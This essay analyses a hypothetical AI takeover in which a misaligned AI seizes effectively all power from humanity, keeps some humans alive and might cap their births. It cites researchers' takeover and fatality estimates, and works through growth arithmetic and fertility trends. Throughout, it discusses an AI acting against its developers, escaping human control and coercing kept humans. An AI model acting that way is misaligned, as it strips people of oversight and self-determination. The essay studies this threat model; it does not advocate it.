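# Reproductive freedom and population caps for humans kept by a misaligned AI

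## The scenario and the claim about births

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems seize control of the world from humans and keep it. Much of the writing on the subject assumes that everyone would then die, but some researchers think the AI might leave people alive because sparing them would take almost none of its resources. The survivors would live on whatever terms the AI set. One prediction is that it would limit births before any other freedom, because a growing population needs more resources with each generation and the AI may want only a small population of constant size.

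The AI in this scenario is *misaligned*, meaning its goals differ from what its makers intended. It has taken effectively all power and keeps some humans alive. This report calls the AI the *keeper* and the people who depend on it for space, energy and safety *kept humans*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, defined takeover narrowly in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). To count as a takeover, the AIs must act egregiously against their developer's intentions, no human group can control them, and they must seize effectively all power rather than acquire it through deals with humans that the AIs mostly honour.

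Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, described the same thing more plainly in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that after a takeover, AI systems "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He saw a high risk of this within three years. In an interview the same month, he gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows development, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of an actual takeover next year lower, at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

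### Why an AI with all power might spare people

An AI that was wholly indifferent to people would probably kill them without aiming to. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) laid out the reasoning in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Living things contain energy that the AI could use. If it enclosed the Sun to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. Humans who had built one superintelligence could also build another, which might compete with the first.

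Greenblatt accepted that indifference would be fatal, but argued that an AI could avoid killing everyone by accepting a short delay. An AI that expands its industry as fast as it can would wreck the human habitat, and making room for people would slow it by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. A delay of that length would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth itself would require more resources than moving people into shelters, though probably still less than a billionth of the total. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their minds that run on computers, might take a trillionth.

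So a *weak preference*, one that an agent will satisfy only if doing so takes a tiny share of its resources, could be enough to save people. Greenblatt gave two reasons why an AI might act as if it had one. It might care slightly about humans for their own sake because of how its preferences formed. Or others might offer it something in return for keeping humans alive. These others could be aliens that the AI meets in space, or distant parties that it never meets. The distant parties would deal with it through what decision theorists call acausal trade, in which each side does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same.

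Greenblatt thought some small motivation of this kind was about 85% likely to exist. He gave it a roughly 20% chance of failing to help, for instance because several AIs were racing each other and could not accept even a short delay, or because the AI was too impatient to wait. That left about a 70% chance that small motivations would exist and be enough. On that basis, he put the risk of human extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He added about 4% for an AI that actively wanted people dead and about 5% for killing during the takeover, for a total of around 25%. In the other three quarters of cases he expected about 35% of people to die, which brings the expected toll to about half of everyone alive. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are best read as one informed person's guesses.

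The expected death toll can be half of humanity even if a toll near half is unlikely. In the discussion under Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), a forum user named Linch found fewer than 5% dead and more than 95% dead both more plausible than anything near 35%. In the same discussion, in May 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill gave a more hopeful estimate than Greenblatt's for the species as a whole. He put the chance that the human species continues past 2100 if AI disempowers humanity at more than 50%, and perhaps at 80% or more. He estimated that present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the resources in the solar system alone, and that a tiny fraction of that amount would sustain the species. He argued that the species could therefore survive if just a few AIs cared a little, perhaps out of nostalgia,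 or honoured a promise they had made to win human allies.

MacAskill's estimate is about the species, while Greenblatt's toll covers only the people now living. The difference matters for births because the species would count as surviving through a few thousand people and their descendants, even if nearly everyone else had died.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Soares reject the hopeful reading. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI would not have a reason to spare the Earth just because doing so took few resources. The Earth intercepts about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, and an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors to keep the Earth lit would give up that share of the light. Yudkowsky compared this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it but won't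 send the money because he doesn't want to.

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will live well only if the AI cares about that in particular, not if they merely happen to serve some other goal. An AI that valued truth, beauty or symmetry could satisfy that taste better by rearranging the atoms that people are made of. Even an AI with a taste that only humans could satisfy would do better to clone the most suitable humans and store them with few resources, much as farmers who care about egg counts keep hens in cages.

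*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same website, argues that slight caring would not be reassuring either. It supposes, for argument's sake, that an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI's other preferences would probably distort that one. It might edit people to suit itself, hold them forever to the values of the 2020s, or digitise their brains to save matter. The article concludes that the AI probably would not keep even a small, happy enclave of humans.

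The two camps agree that keeping humans alive would take relatively little energy. Yudkowsky himself observed that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would run everyone alive. They disagree about whether a misaligned AI would have a motive to provide that energy, and whether that motive would be to keep people as they are. Nobody has a way to measure this yet. One reader who replied to Greenblatt shared many of his intuitions but still could not go above a 10 to 15% chance that such an AI would care even slightly. The claim about births covers only what people could expect if Greenblatt and MacAskill are right about survival.

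### The argument for a limit on births

Greenblatt's billionth is mainly the cost of waiting while the people now alive get out of the way of industry, and the AI pays it once. Descendants are another matter, since their upkeep has no end date and their number has no obvious ceiling. The argument that a keeper would limit births starts from this difference. It has four premises:

1. Each living person costs the keeper something in energy, matter, space and protection.
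2. If nobody limits births, the number of kept humans grows without limit.
3. A small number of people is enough to satisfy the keeper's concern for humanity.
4. Other freedoms, such as speech, worship or the choice of work, cost the keeper a roughly fixed amount per person.

The conclusion is that a keeper with only a weak preference for human survival will limit births before it limits other freedoms. If each person uses resources and the population grows without limit, people will eventually need more than any fixed supply. If a few people are enough to satisfy the keeper's preference, it loses nothing it values by stopping the growth. If the other freedoms use a fixed amount of resources per person, removing them saves little, whereas capping the population limits the resources needed for everything.

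The reader who doubted Greenblatt's odds also described an AI to which this reasoning would apply. Suppose the AI counts killing one living human as a loss of 1, humans' use of a star as a gain of 10, and its own use of that star as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be a loss of eight billion, far more than it could gain from one star, so it would spare them. But it would never give them a star, because it would lose 990 by doing so. Such an AI objects to killing people who exist but gains nothing when more people come into existence. The reader put the chance that an AI would spare people because of preferences like these at only about 1%.

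The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody explicitly predicted that a different kind of AI keeper would restrict births. In that essay, an AI keeps a small human population as an emergency repair crew in case a solar flare or a similar disaster disables its machines. The humans live in comfort but "don't breed freely", because each extra person would take food, energy and living space that the AI could use elsewhere, and because a small population is easier to watch and less likely to organise a revolt. A. Nobody thought the arrangement was most likely to break down over births, given how strongly people want children, and imagined the AI granting permission to have them by lottery or as a reward for service. The scenario is weakest in its reason for keeping humans, since A. Nobody conceded that a superintelligent AI could almost certainly build something better than a human repair crew.

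Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar observation about livestock. Even farmers who are fond of their cattle do not let them mate as they please, because breeding matters too much to the farm's profits. In both cases the keeper controls breeding because it wants something from the animals or the people. A keeper with a weak preference wants only that people exist, and *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues from this difference that the outcome would be much kinder. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract value from them, and a mature superintelligence would have no such use for people. If it kept them at all, it could make their lives as good as their share of resources allowed. That share would still have an absolute limit, and if births made the population outgrow it, even a keeper with no wish to exploit or mistreat anyone would have to respond.

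All four premises can be tested. People clearly use resources, since each body burns 100 watts, but it is less clear how soon a growing population would use a noticeable share of what an AI with the resources of many stars has. The demographic record of modern societies gives reason to doubt that kept humans would multiply. Whether a few people would be enough depends on what the AI values, since an AI that valued each human life would want more of them, while one that valued the survival of the species might not.

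The premise about other freedoms holds up fairly well for ordinary liberties. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimated that several superintelligent AI guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. With guards like that, people could say, believe and do almost anything without endangering the keeper. The freedom to build another AI is an exception. Soares's worry about a second superintelligence applies however few humans there are, and a rival could take far more from the keeper than any number of births would. A keeper would therefore have reason to ban AI research on the first day, long before population growth mattered to it. The freedom to settle new territory is another exception, because settlers take resources directly. So the freedom to have children would be the first restricted only among freedoms that neither threaten the keeper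 nor lay claim to new land.

### Fertility rates, caps, quotas and rations

Demographers measure childbearing with the *total fertility rate*, the average number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. They calculate it by adding up the birth rates of women of every age in a given year, so it describes that year and may not match how many children any actual woman has. *Replacement fertility* is the rate at which each generation just replaces the last. Where few children die, it is about 2.1. Two children replace two parents, and the extra 0.1 is needed because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can become mothers. If a third of girls died young, replacement fertility would be above 3.

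Premise 2 is in effect a prediction about this number. If people keep dying at ordinary ages, their population can grow without limit only if fertility stays above replacement. At a rate of 4.2, each generation is about twice as large as the one before, while at 1.05 it is half as large and a keeper worried about growth would not need to intervene.

A keeper that did want to limit the population could do so in several ways, which would affect people differently. A *population cap* is an upper limit on how many people may be alive at one time. Under a cap of 10,000, with an average lifespan of 80 years, about 125 people die each year and about 125 can be born. A cap does not fix the size of any family, since one couple could have five children if enough others had none. A *birth quota* limits how many children a person, couple or community may have, without setting the total population. With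 a quota of two children per couple, a population would slowly shrink, because some people would have one child or none and other couples could not have more than two to compensate.

If a keeper lets the human population fall but cares whether humans exist, it has to set any cap above the *minimum viable population*. This is the smallest population likely to survive for a stated time despite inbreeding and chance.

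A *ration* is the fixed amount or share of resources that the keeper leaves to humans. A ration alone doesn't forbid births. If the population doubled on a fixed amount, each person would have half as much to live on, and hardship would eventually stop the growth without any decision by the keeper. The keeper has to make a decision only if it also guarantees a *welfare floor*, a minimum standard of living for every person born. The largest population the ration can support is then the ration divided by the amount each person needs to reach the floor. For example, a ration of one gigawatt and a floor of ten kilowatts per person, a hundred times what a human body uses, would support 100,000 people. Once that many are alive, the keeper must enlarge the ration, lower the floor or refuse the next birth.

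## How the cost of unlimited births compounds

A population that grows by a constant percentage each year will eventually outgrow any fixed supply of energy. How long this takes depends on four quantities. Let N be the number of people alive at the start, c the power each of them uses, r the yearly growth rate and B the ration. After t years there are N e^(rt) people, where e is a constant of about 2.718, and together they use cN e^(rt). The ration is full when this equals B. Solving for t gives the time until that happens:

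T = (1/r) ln(B / cN)

The ration could support B / cN times the starting population. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by only 2.3 each time B / cN grows tenfold. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner used the same formula in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975) to argue that emigration into space could not solve overcrowding on Earth.

Suppose the keeper sets aside a trillionth of the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. That is 380 trillion watts, or about 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Suppose also that 8.2 billion people each use 10 kilowatts and that their number grows by 1% a year. The 10 kilowatts and the 1% are only illustrations, and 10 kilowatts is generous, since von Hoerner's figures for world energy use in 1972 work out at less than 1.8 kilowatts per person. The starting population uses 82 trillion watts, and the ration can support 38 billion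 people, about 4.6 times as many. The population would reach that limit in about 153 years, which is the natural logarithm of 4.6 (about 1.53) divided by 0.01.

If the population grows by 1% a year, making its ration a thousand times larger delays the point at which it outgrows the ration by only ln(1,000) / 0.01, or about 690 years, whatever the ration's original size.

| Ration | People it supports at 10 kW each | Years until full at 1% growth |
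|---|---|---|
| A trillionth of the Sun's output | 38 billion | 153 |
| A billionth of the Sun's output | 38 trillion | 844 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^22 | about 2,900 |
| A trillionth of the output of all reachable stars | 3 × 10^31 | about 5,000 |
| The output of all reachable stars | 3 × 10^43 | about 7,700 |

The last two rows go beyond one star because Greenblatt estimated the resources an AI would give up by sparing humans as a fraction of everything it could eventually reach. They use the figure of 4 billion reachable galaxies from *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* and von Hoerner's 200 billion stars for the Milky Way, and assume that every galaxy is similar to ours and every star is as bright as the Sun. They leave out travel time between stars, so they greatly overstate how quickly humans could reach new resources. Even so, 1% growth would use up the reachable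 universe in less time than has passed since people invented farming.

How long an energy ration lasts depends much more on the population's growth rate than on the ration's size. A trillionth of the Sun's output would last 77 years if the population grew 2% a year, and more than 1,500 years if it grew 0.1%. Using less energy per person has a smaller effect. At 1% growth, the ration would last 460 years longer if people could live on the 100 watts that a human body burns. Starting with fewer people helps more. If only 10,000 survived the takeover, their descendants, also growing 1% a year, would take about 1,500 years to need the whole ration.

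The growth rate is also the hardest of the four quantities to predict. *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to the historical record of world population and found that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the number of people. On such a curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the population reaches infinity in a finite time, in this case on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Hoerner still took the projection seriously in the 1970s as a sign that something drastic would happen within decades, though not as a literal forecast. But the growth rate has fallen since the late 1960s, and world population will probably peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, according to the blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). The 1% in the example is therefore an assumption about kept humans, and if their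 growth rate were zero or negative, they would never fill the ration.

### Expansion into space

Heat would limit the number of kept humans who could live on Earth, even if the keeper gave them all the energy they asked for. People turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Von Hoerner calculated that to keep warming to 1°C, they could release no more than about 2.1 × 10^15 watts from sources other than the sunlight that already falls on the planet. At 10 kilowatts each, that is enough for 210 billion people. A population of 8.2 billion growing by 1% a year would reach that number in about 320 years.

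Leaving the Earth would postpone the limit, though not for long. Nothing travels faster than light, so settlers could at most occupy a sphere whose radius grows by one light year per year. The sphere's volume grows with the cube of time, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling, from 3% a year after a century to 1% after three centuries and 0.1% after three thousand years. A population that keeps growing at 1% a year will therefore grow faster than the space available to it after three centuries, and begin to use up any spare room.

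Von Hoerner worked this out for 2% growth, roughly the world's rate when he wrote. The population would outpace the frontier once the sphere's radius reached about 150 light years. He estimated that the sphere would then contain 30,000 habitable planets and that people would fill them all in 500 years. He seems to have mistaken the sphere's volume, about 500,000 cubic parsecs, for the number of stars in it. His figure for the density of stars gives fewer than 2,000 habitable planets, which people would fill in a little under 400 years. This sixteenfold error changes the answer by only about 140 years because the time grows with the logarithm of the number of planets.

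He also considered the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal that a civilisation take Jupiter apart and build a shell around the Sun from the pieces. The shell would have 560 million times the Earth's surface area, but at 2% growth it would be full in 1,000 years.

Slower growth runs into the same problem later. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *One possible issue with radically increased lifespan* estimated that a population growing by just 0.1% a year would outgrow the space it could settle after about 30,000 years, even if it spread at nearly the speed of light, and would not yet have crossed the Milky Way. Another commenter thought it too optimistic to assume that resources would grow even with the cube of time. Settlers would use up the resources at the centre first, and hauling more inward from the edge would be worthwhile only up to a certain distance. People would then live in a shell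 around a depleted interior, and their resources would grow only with the square of time. *Galactic Colonization Limited By The Inability To Expand Exponentially* (2009) reported that Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum of Pennsylvania State University had suggested such limits as the reason nobody has seen aliens. They argued that finite resources rule out the exponential spread that would have brought other civilisations within sight.

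Space could support a population that grew by a constant number of people rather than a constant percentage. The thread on lifespans gives the example of people who never die and have exactly two children per couple. Each generation adds as many people as the last, so the total rises in a straight line. If 8.2 billion people were added every 30 years, they would fill the smallest ration in the table in about 110 years, but the Sun's whole output would be enough for 140 trillion years, far longer than the Sun will shine. With one child per couple, each generation would be half the size of the last, and the total would never exceed twice the starting number even though nobody died. Exponential growth therefore requires an average of more than one child per parent, however long people live.

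A keeper, though, loses any star that its humans settle, unless it didn't want that star, whereas a free civilisation would gain one. Letting kept humans expand could therefore relieve the pressure on their ration only by making the ration larger.

### Why growth matters most to a patient keeper

All this lies centuries ahead, and a keeper might care little about costs that far off. Economists describe such an attitude with a discount rate, the percentage by which a cost counts for less with each year of delay. If the keeper's discount rate is d, the total cost of the humans, added up over all future years and weighted in this way, is

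cN / (d − r)

as long as d is greater than r. Each year the upkeep rises by r while its weight falls by d, so the weighted cost shrinks by the difference. If d is equal to r or smaller, the weighted cost never shrinks and the sum has no finite value.

The cost of population growth depends heavily on how far the keeper's discount rate exceeds the growth rate. A keeper that discounts at 5% a year counts a constant population as costing 20 years of its present upkeep, and a population growing by 1% a year as costing 25, so growth is a minor expense. At a discount rate of 2%, the two figures are 50 and 100 years. At 1.1%, they are about 91 and 1,000. At 1% or below, the growing population's cost is infinite, while the constant population's is still finite. In practice, the humans would eventually claim everything the keeper owned, which limits the cost to that amount. A patient keeper would count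 that loss almost in full.

Greenblatt's argument about survival gives some reason to think a keeper would be patient. He warned that a small motivation to spare people would not be enough if the AI was so impatient that a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of what it valued. An AI that discounts at 1% a year loses about a twelfth of 1% from a month's delay, which is more than 800 times that threshold. So an AI impatient enough not to mind 1% population growth would probably not have waited for people to get out of the way unless it cared about them quite a lot. Greenblatt put the chance of such a strong motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, at perhaps 30%. He also thought that impatient AIs were less likely to take over, because much of what they wanted might lose its value before the takeover was finished and they would be more willing to accept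 a deal from humans.

If people survive because the AI has a weak preference for keeping them alive, it probably cares about the distant future, and population growth at any steady rate would concern it. This inference would fail if the AI could save people without slowing down, for example by moving them quickly into shelters. It also assumes that the AI discounts the future at a constant rate, as economists' models usually do, and nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would.

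A patient AI would care about the resources a growing population would use in the distant future, but it would not need to limit births soon. At 1% growth a year, 8.2 billion people would take about 1,500 years to use a millionth of the Sun's output. The AI could wait centuries before limiting births, and if people still died at ordinary ages, it could then reduce the population within a few generations by allowing fewer births. It would have less freedom to wait if medicine had ended ageing and it was unwilling to kill anyone, because every birth it allowed would permanently add to the resources it had to provide.

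### Free births and a guaranteed living

A growing population takes more of the keeper's resources only if the keeper has to provide for everyone who is born. The American ecologist Garrett Hardin thought free births were a public problem because of this obligation. His 1968 article in *Science*, "The Tragedy of the Commons", describes herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal gets all the profit from it, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Each herder therefore has a reason to keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

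Hardin applied the same reasoning to families. If every family lived only on what it had, he argued, the number of its children would concern no one else, because parents who had too many would bear the consequences. A welfare state spreads those consequences over all taxpayers. Hardin concluded that a society could not keep both the freedom to have children and an equal claim on the common supply for everyone born. He wanted to end that freedom through coercion that most of the people affected had agreed to.

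The logic holds only where people want more children than the supply can support, and birth rates in many welfare states have since fallen too low to replace the population. Where people do want that many, the keeper is in the position of Hardin's taxpayers. Hardin expected people to vote for the limits they would live under, but a keeper with effectively all power would not need their agreement.

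The conflict arises much sooner if the people are digital minds, which run on computers and may be copied from human brains or built from scratch. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that a computer can copy such a mind as fast as hardware becomes available. Population changes that would take humans several centuries could then happen in a fraction of a lifetime. If owners kept making copies until each one earned only enough to cover its running costs, wages could fall below what a human needs to survive. Humans would depend on transfers from the rich, but so would a rapidly growing number of digital minds, whose claims would be "effectively insatiable".

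Three years later, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argued in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a universal basic income could coexist with free reproduction for a very long time among biological people, but that society would have to regulate the reproduction of digital minds "in the short run rather than the very long run". They also favored regulation because someone who could mass-produce voters for a cause would make one person, one vote meaningless, and because a company, lacking a parent's sympathy, might create minds whose lives were not worth living.

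This matters for kept humans because uploading them is the way to keep them that uses the least energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagined that the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, so each digital mind would need 1/120 as much energy as a human. In the earlier example, that saving would make the ration last 480 years longer at 1% annual growth. But if the uploads were free to copy themselves and doubled their number every year, they would reach the limit of the same ration in about nine years. A keeper that uploaded people to save energy could therefore lose the saving within a decade unless it also controlled copying.

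Bostrom and Shulman wanted limits on reproduction even in a future where humans and digital minds live together on good terms, and even though they cared about the welfare of everyone involved. Such limits are therefore not a sign that a keeper is hostile, since a benevolent one with finite resources might impose them too.

### A fixed ration without a birth limit

One objection is that a keeper could give humans a fixed ration of energy and space, guard the boundary, and let them have as many children as they liked. The keeper's cost would be B each year, however many people lived inside. Discounted over all time, that comes to B / d, which is finite for any discount rate d above zero. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a similar arrangement, in which the AIs grant humanity an allotment, and making it a safe and pleasant place to live takes only a fraction of what they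 have already granted.

The objection is right about the keeper's costs, but growth would still shrink each person's share of the ration. In the example, 38 billion people have 10 kilowatts each after 153 years. If the population kept growing at 1% a year, each person would have 1 kilowatt after another 230 years. After 230 years more, each would have 100 watts, which is what a human body burns, leaving nothing for growing food or heating a home. Growth would have to stop before then, whether because people chose smaller families, made rules or went hungry.

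People sharing the ration might well make their own rules about births. If everyone had an equal claim on it, each new child would slightly reduce everyone else's share, which is Hardin's problem. They could avoid this by dividing the ration into family holdings that parents pass on to their children. Large families would then become poorer without affecting their neighbours, but the children would suffer for a decision they did not make. A community could also require parents to set aside a full share for a child before having one. That would amount to a birth limit based on wealth, imposed by the community rather than the keeper.

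The keeper's values determine whether it would guarantee a welfare floor, which would give it a reason of its own to limit births. An AI that wanted only the human species to continue would have no need to prevent poverty or limit births, since a crowded and miserable population would satisfy it as well as a comfortable one. An AI that cared about individuals might want more of them and willingly enlarge the ration.

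The prediction best fits an AI that cares about people once they exist but sees no value in creating more. The reader who replied to Greenblatt described a keeper partly like this. If that keeper counted a preventable death from hunger as a loss, just as it counted a killing, each birth beyond what the ration could support would force it to give up more energy or accept a loss. Preventing the birth would take almost no energy. Outside parties who paid the AI to keep humans alive might also make decent living conditions part of the deal.

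### Births compared with other freedoms

If the keeper does guarantee a floor and wants to save energy, ending births would save far more than ending any ordinary liberty. Suppose free travel, worship, speech and choice of work together doubled the power each person used, from 10 to 20 kilowatts. At 1% growth the population doubles in 69 years, so abolishing all these freedoms would make the ration last 69 years longer. After that, the keeper would face the same problem with a population that had no freedoms. A cap on births would solve the problem permanently and allow every other freedom.

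The freedom to build a rival AI is still the exception, because even a small chance of a rival could mean a larger expected loss than everything the keeper gives humans. Suppose a rival would take half of the keeper's resources, and the keeper will give up at most a billionth of them for humans. It would then accept at most a two-in-a-billion chance that human research ever produced such a rival. Even a few thousand people could pose a greater risk than that, centuries before their population grew enough to use up a small ration of resources.

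If the keeper banned AI research, the way it enforced the ban would determine how many other freedoms people lost. Bostrom and Shulman argued that any society with digital minds would need some power to inspect all hardware that could run them, including privately owned computers, since someone could otherwise secretly create minds and abuse them. They thought such searches could still protect privacy, because the inspector could be a digital mind that saw everything on a machine, reported only whether a crime had taken place, and then erased its memory of the visit. They also warned that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. A keeper that trusted its inspectors could allow people ordinary computers and private conversations, but one that worried about hidden programs might ban computers, encryption and much of computer science, and people would feel those losses long before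 any limit on births.

The order hardly matters for uploads, because they run on hardware that the keeper has to control for its own safety. A keeper that decides which programs may run on that hardware already decides whether anyone can be copied.

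## Whether kept humans would multiply

Kept humans could outgrow a ration only if women went on having more than about two children each. In more than half of all countries, women already have fewer than that. World fertility fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.3 in 2023, according to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025). Fertility is below replacement in all ten of the largest economies. The main exception is sub-Saharan Africa, which has high fertility and about a third of the world's births.

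The newest official projection, the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from the UN's estimate of about 30% a decade earlier. In the central projection, the population peaks at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100 (IISD, *Global Population to Peak This Century*).

Births may already be falling faster than the UN expected. The economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, concluded that humanity is probably below replacement fertility as of 2026, which had never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. They put global replacement at nearly 2.2 births per woman, because more children die in poor countries, and they think world fertility is now roughly at that level. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement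 rate for the first time*, reports that on their numbers the population peaks at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades before the UN's date. In recent data, 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. Singapore's fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025, and South Korea's is still only about 0.8 after rising for two years.

### Why the decline could last

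In *With a Whimper*, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, worked out where such rates lead. They assumed that the world follows the UN's projection until 2100 and that every country then settles at 1.66 children per woman, the US rate in 2020. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. By 2350 there would be 20 million births a year, down from around 140 million in 2022. The exact rate makes little difference. At 1.8 children per woman, 23% of all human lives would still be to come, and at 1.0 the share would be 14%.

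If kept humans behaved like this, a population cap might never constrain them. At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about 19% smaller than the one before, so with 30 years between generations, 8.2 billion people would shrink to 10,000 in about 1,900 years. At South Korea's rate, it would take about 430 years. A keeper that wanted only a few thousand humans could get them by waiting, but would then need a way to stop the decline.

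Fertility could stay low for that long. The total fertility rate can mislead because it falls when women postpone having children and recovers when they have them later, even if family sizes end up the same. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) therefore looked at cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in the same period have over their lives. Where it has fallen low, it has not rebounded. More women have no children, and mothers have smaller families. Government payments and other policies to encourage births can raise the yearly rate a good deal but have little effect on how many children women eventually have. Geruso and Spears had earlier cited a forecast by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that world fertility has a 90% chance of staying below replacement until 2300.

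Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick see no sign of a floor under falling fertility rates. They split fertility since 1950 in 236 countries into a trend shared by all of them and a trend specific to each. The country-specific trends now drive the decline. They point downward in 219 countries, and none has levelled off. They expect a small rebound as postponed births arrive, followed by rates of about 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe. They think only very religious societies are likely to sustain even 1.8.

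Fertility could also fall for a century and then return to replacement without going above it, in which case the population would settle at a constant size. *Long-term population projections* (2024) found that this size would depend on when the recovery began, since each generation of delay would leave fewer people. A keeper would have no reason to object unless the population settled above the number it was willing to support.

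All this evidence comes from a few decades, a short record for predicting what people will do forever. Kept humans would also experience both AI and a change in the make-up of the population, and Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick wrote that either could alter the trend.

### Selection for large families

If children take after their parents in how many children they have, people from large families will make up a growing share of each generation. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, built this effect into the UN's own model. The UN assumed that once a country's fertility has fallen, it fluctuates around a constant long-run average, which statisticians estimated from 54 five-year periods in 21 countries. Collins and Page replaced the constant average with an equation that animal and plant breeders use:

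change in fertility per generation = h² (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average number of children in the family that a child grows up in. θ is larger than f unless all families are the same size. If three women have zero, one and five children, f is 2, but five of the six children grew up in a family with five children, so θ is about 4.3. h² is heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from differences in their genes.

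Estimates of the heritability (h²) of fertility in modern societies mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3. The statistician Ronald Fisher found in 1930 that a woman could expect 0.21 extra children for each extra child her mother had. Among Danish twins born from 1870 onward, heritability was close to zero before birth rates fell and reached 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. This may be because genes for traits such as a stronger wish for children had little effect on family size until people had contraception and a choice. In another Danish sample, the 8.8% of people with four or more siblings had 15.1% of the next generation's children.

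Including heritability raised projected world fertility at the end of this century from 1.82 to 2.21, and the projected population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. Projected fertility rose to 2.46 in Europe and 2.67 in North America. Collins and Page gave less than a 5% chance that world population would stabilise this century and saw no particular reason why it would later.

Their result depends heavily on how much family sizes vary. They assumed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that random, independent events follow, under which θ is always exactly one more than f. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per woman in every generation, whatever level it starts from, and would climb from 1.66 to 2.1 in about 45 years. If family sizes vary less, selection raises fertility more slowly. Geruso and Spears illustrated a rate of about 1.66 with nine women: one has no children, two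 have one, five have two and one has three. For them, θ exceeds f by only 0.4, so fertility would rise by 0.12 per generation and take more than a century to reach replacement.

Neither pace fits recent history, in which fertility has fallen in nearly every country. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *How Long Will Population Fall?* that, heritability aside, the model assumes world fertility will soon level off near replacement, while other researchers think it could fall far below that. Culture has so far changed much faster than genes. But fertility cannot fall below zero, and selection keeps favoring higher fertility as long as people differ in how many children they want. Selection is therefore a poor guide to the next fifty years but matters much more over the next thousand.

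Selection can also work through upbringing, which can make it fast. If women in a religious community have six children each, and four-fifths of the children stay and raise families of the same size, each generation is 2.4 times as large as the last. With 25 years between generations, the community doubles about every 20 years, roughly as the Amish of North America have done in recent decades. At that rate, 100,000 people would become 3.2 million after a century and 38 billion after about 370 years. They would use up the smallest ration in the earlier example, even if everyone outside the community had died childless.

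A community with large families grows only if enough of its children stay. At six children per woman, it would shrink if fewer than a third of them kept to their parents' way of life, and at three per woman, if fewer than two-thirds did. Children of large families tend to have large families themselves, but that tendency may be too weak to outweigh the children who leave.

The takeover itself might eliminate groups with very high fertility. If a community makes up one in 20,000 of the world's people and the keeper saves 10,000 people at random, there is about a 60% chance that no member of the community survives. If most of humanity survived, as Greenblatt thought likely, some of these groups would almost certainly survive too.

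### What abundance would do

A keeper could take over most of the work and expense of raising children by providing housing, teachers and round-the-clock help. If people no longer needed careers, having a baby also wouldn't threaten their livelihood. If these burdens are what keep families small, easing them should make families larger.

Subsidies have not had that effect so far. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion (US$5.5 billion) to marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year, yet its annual births have dropped below 30,000 for the first time, Aris reports. The demographer Chamie observed in *Rejecting Demographic Arithmetic* (2026) that countries with many years of policies to raise births have not returned to replacement fertility. Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois found no support in the data for the idea that fertility recovers as societies develop, according to IIASA,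 their research institute in Austria. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, a review published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, concluded that short-term changes in income or prices cannot explain the decline. It attributes the decline to "shifting priorities", meaning that parenthood has become less important to adults relative to their other goals.

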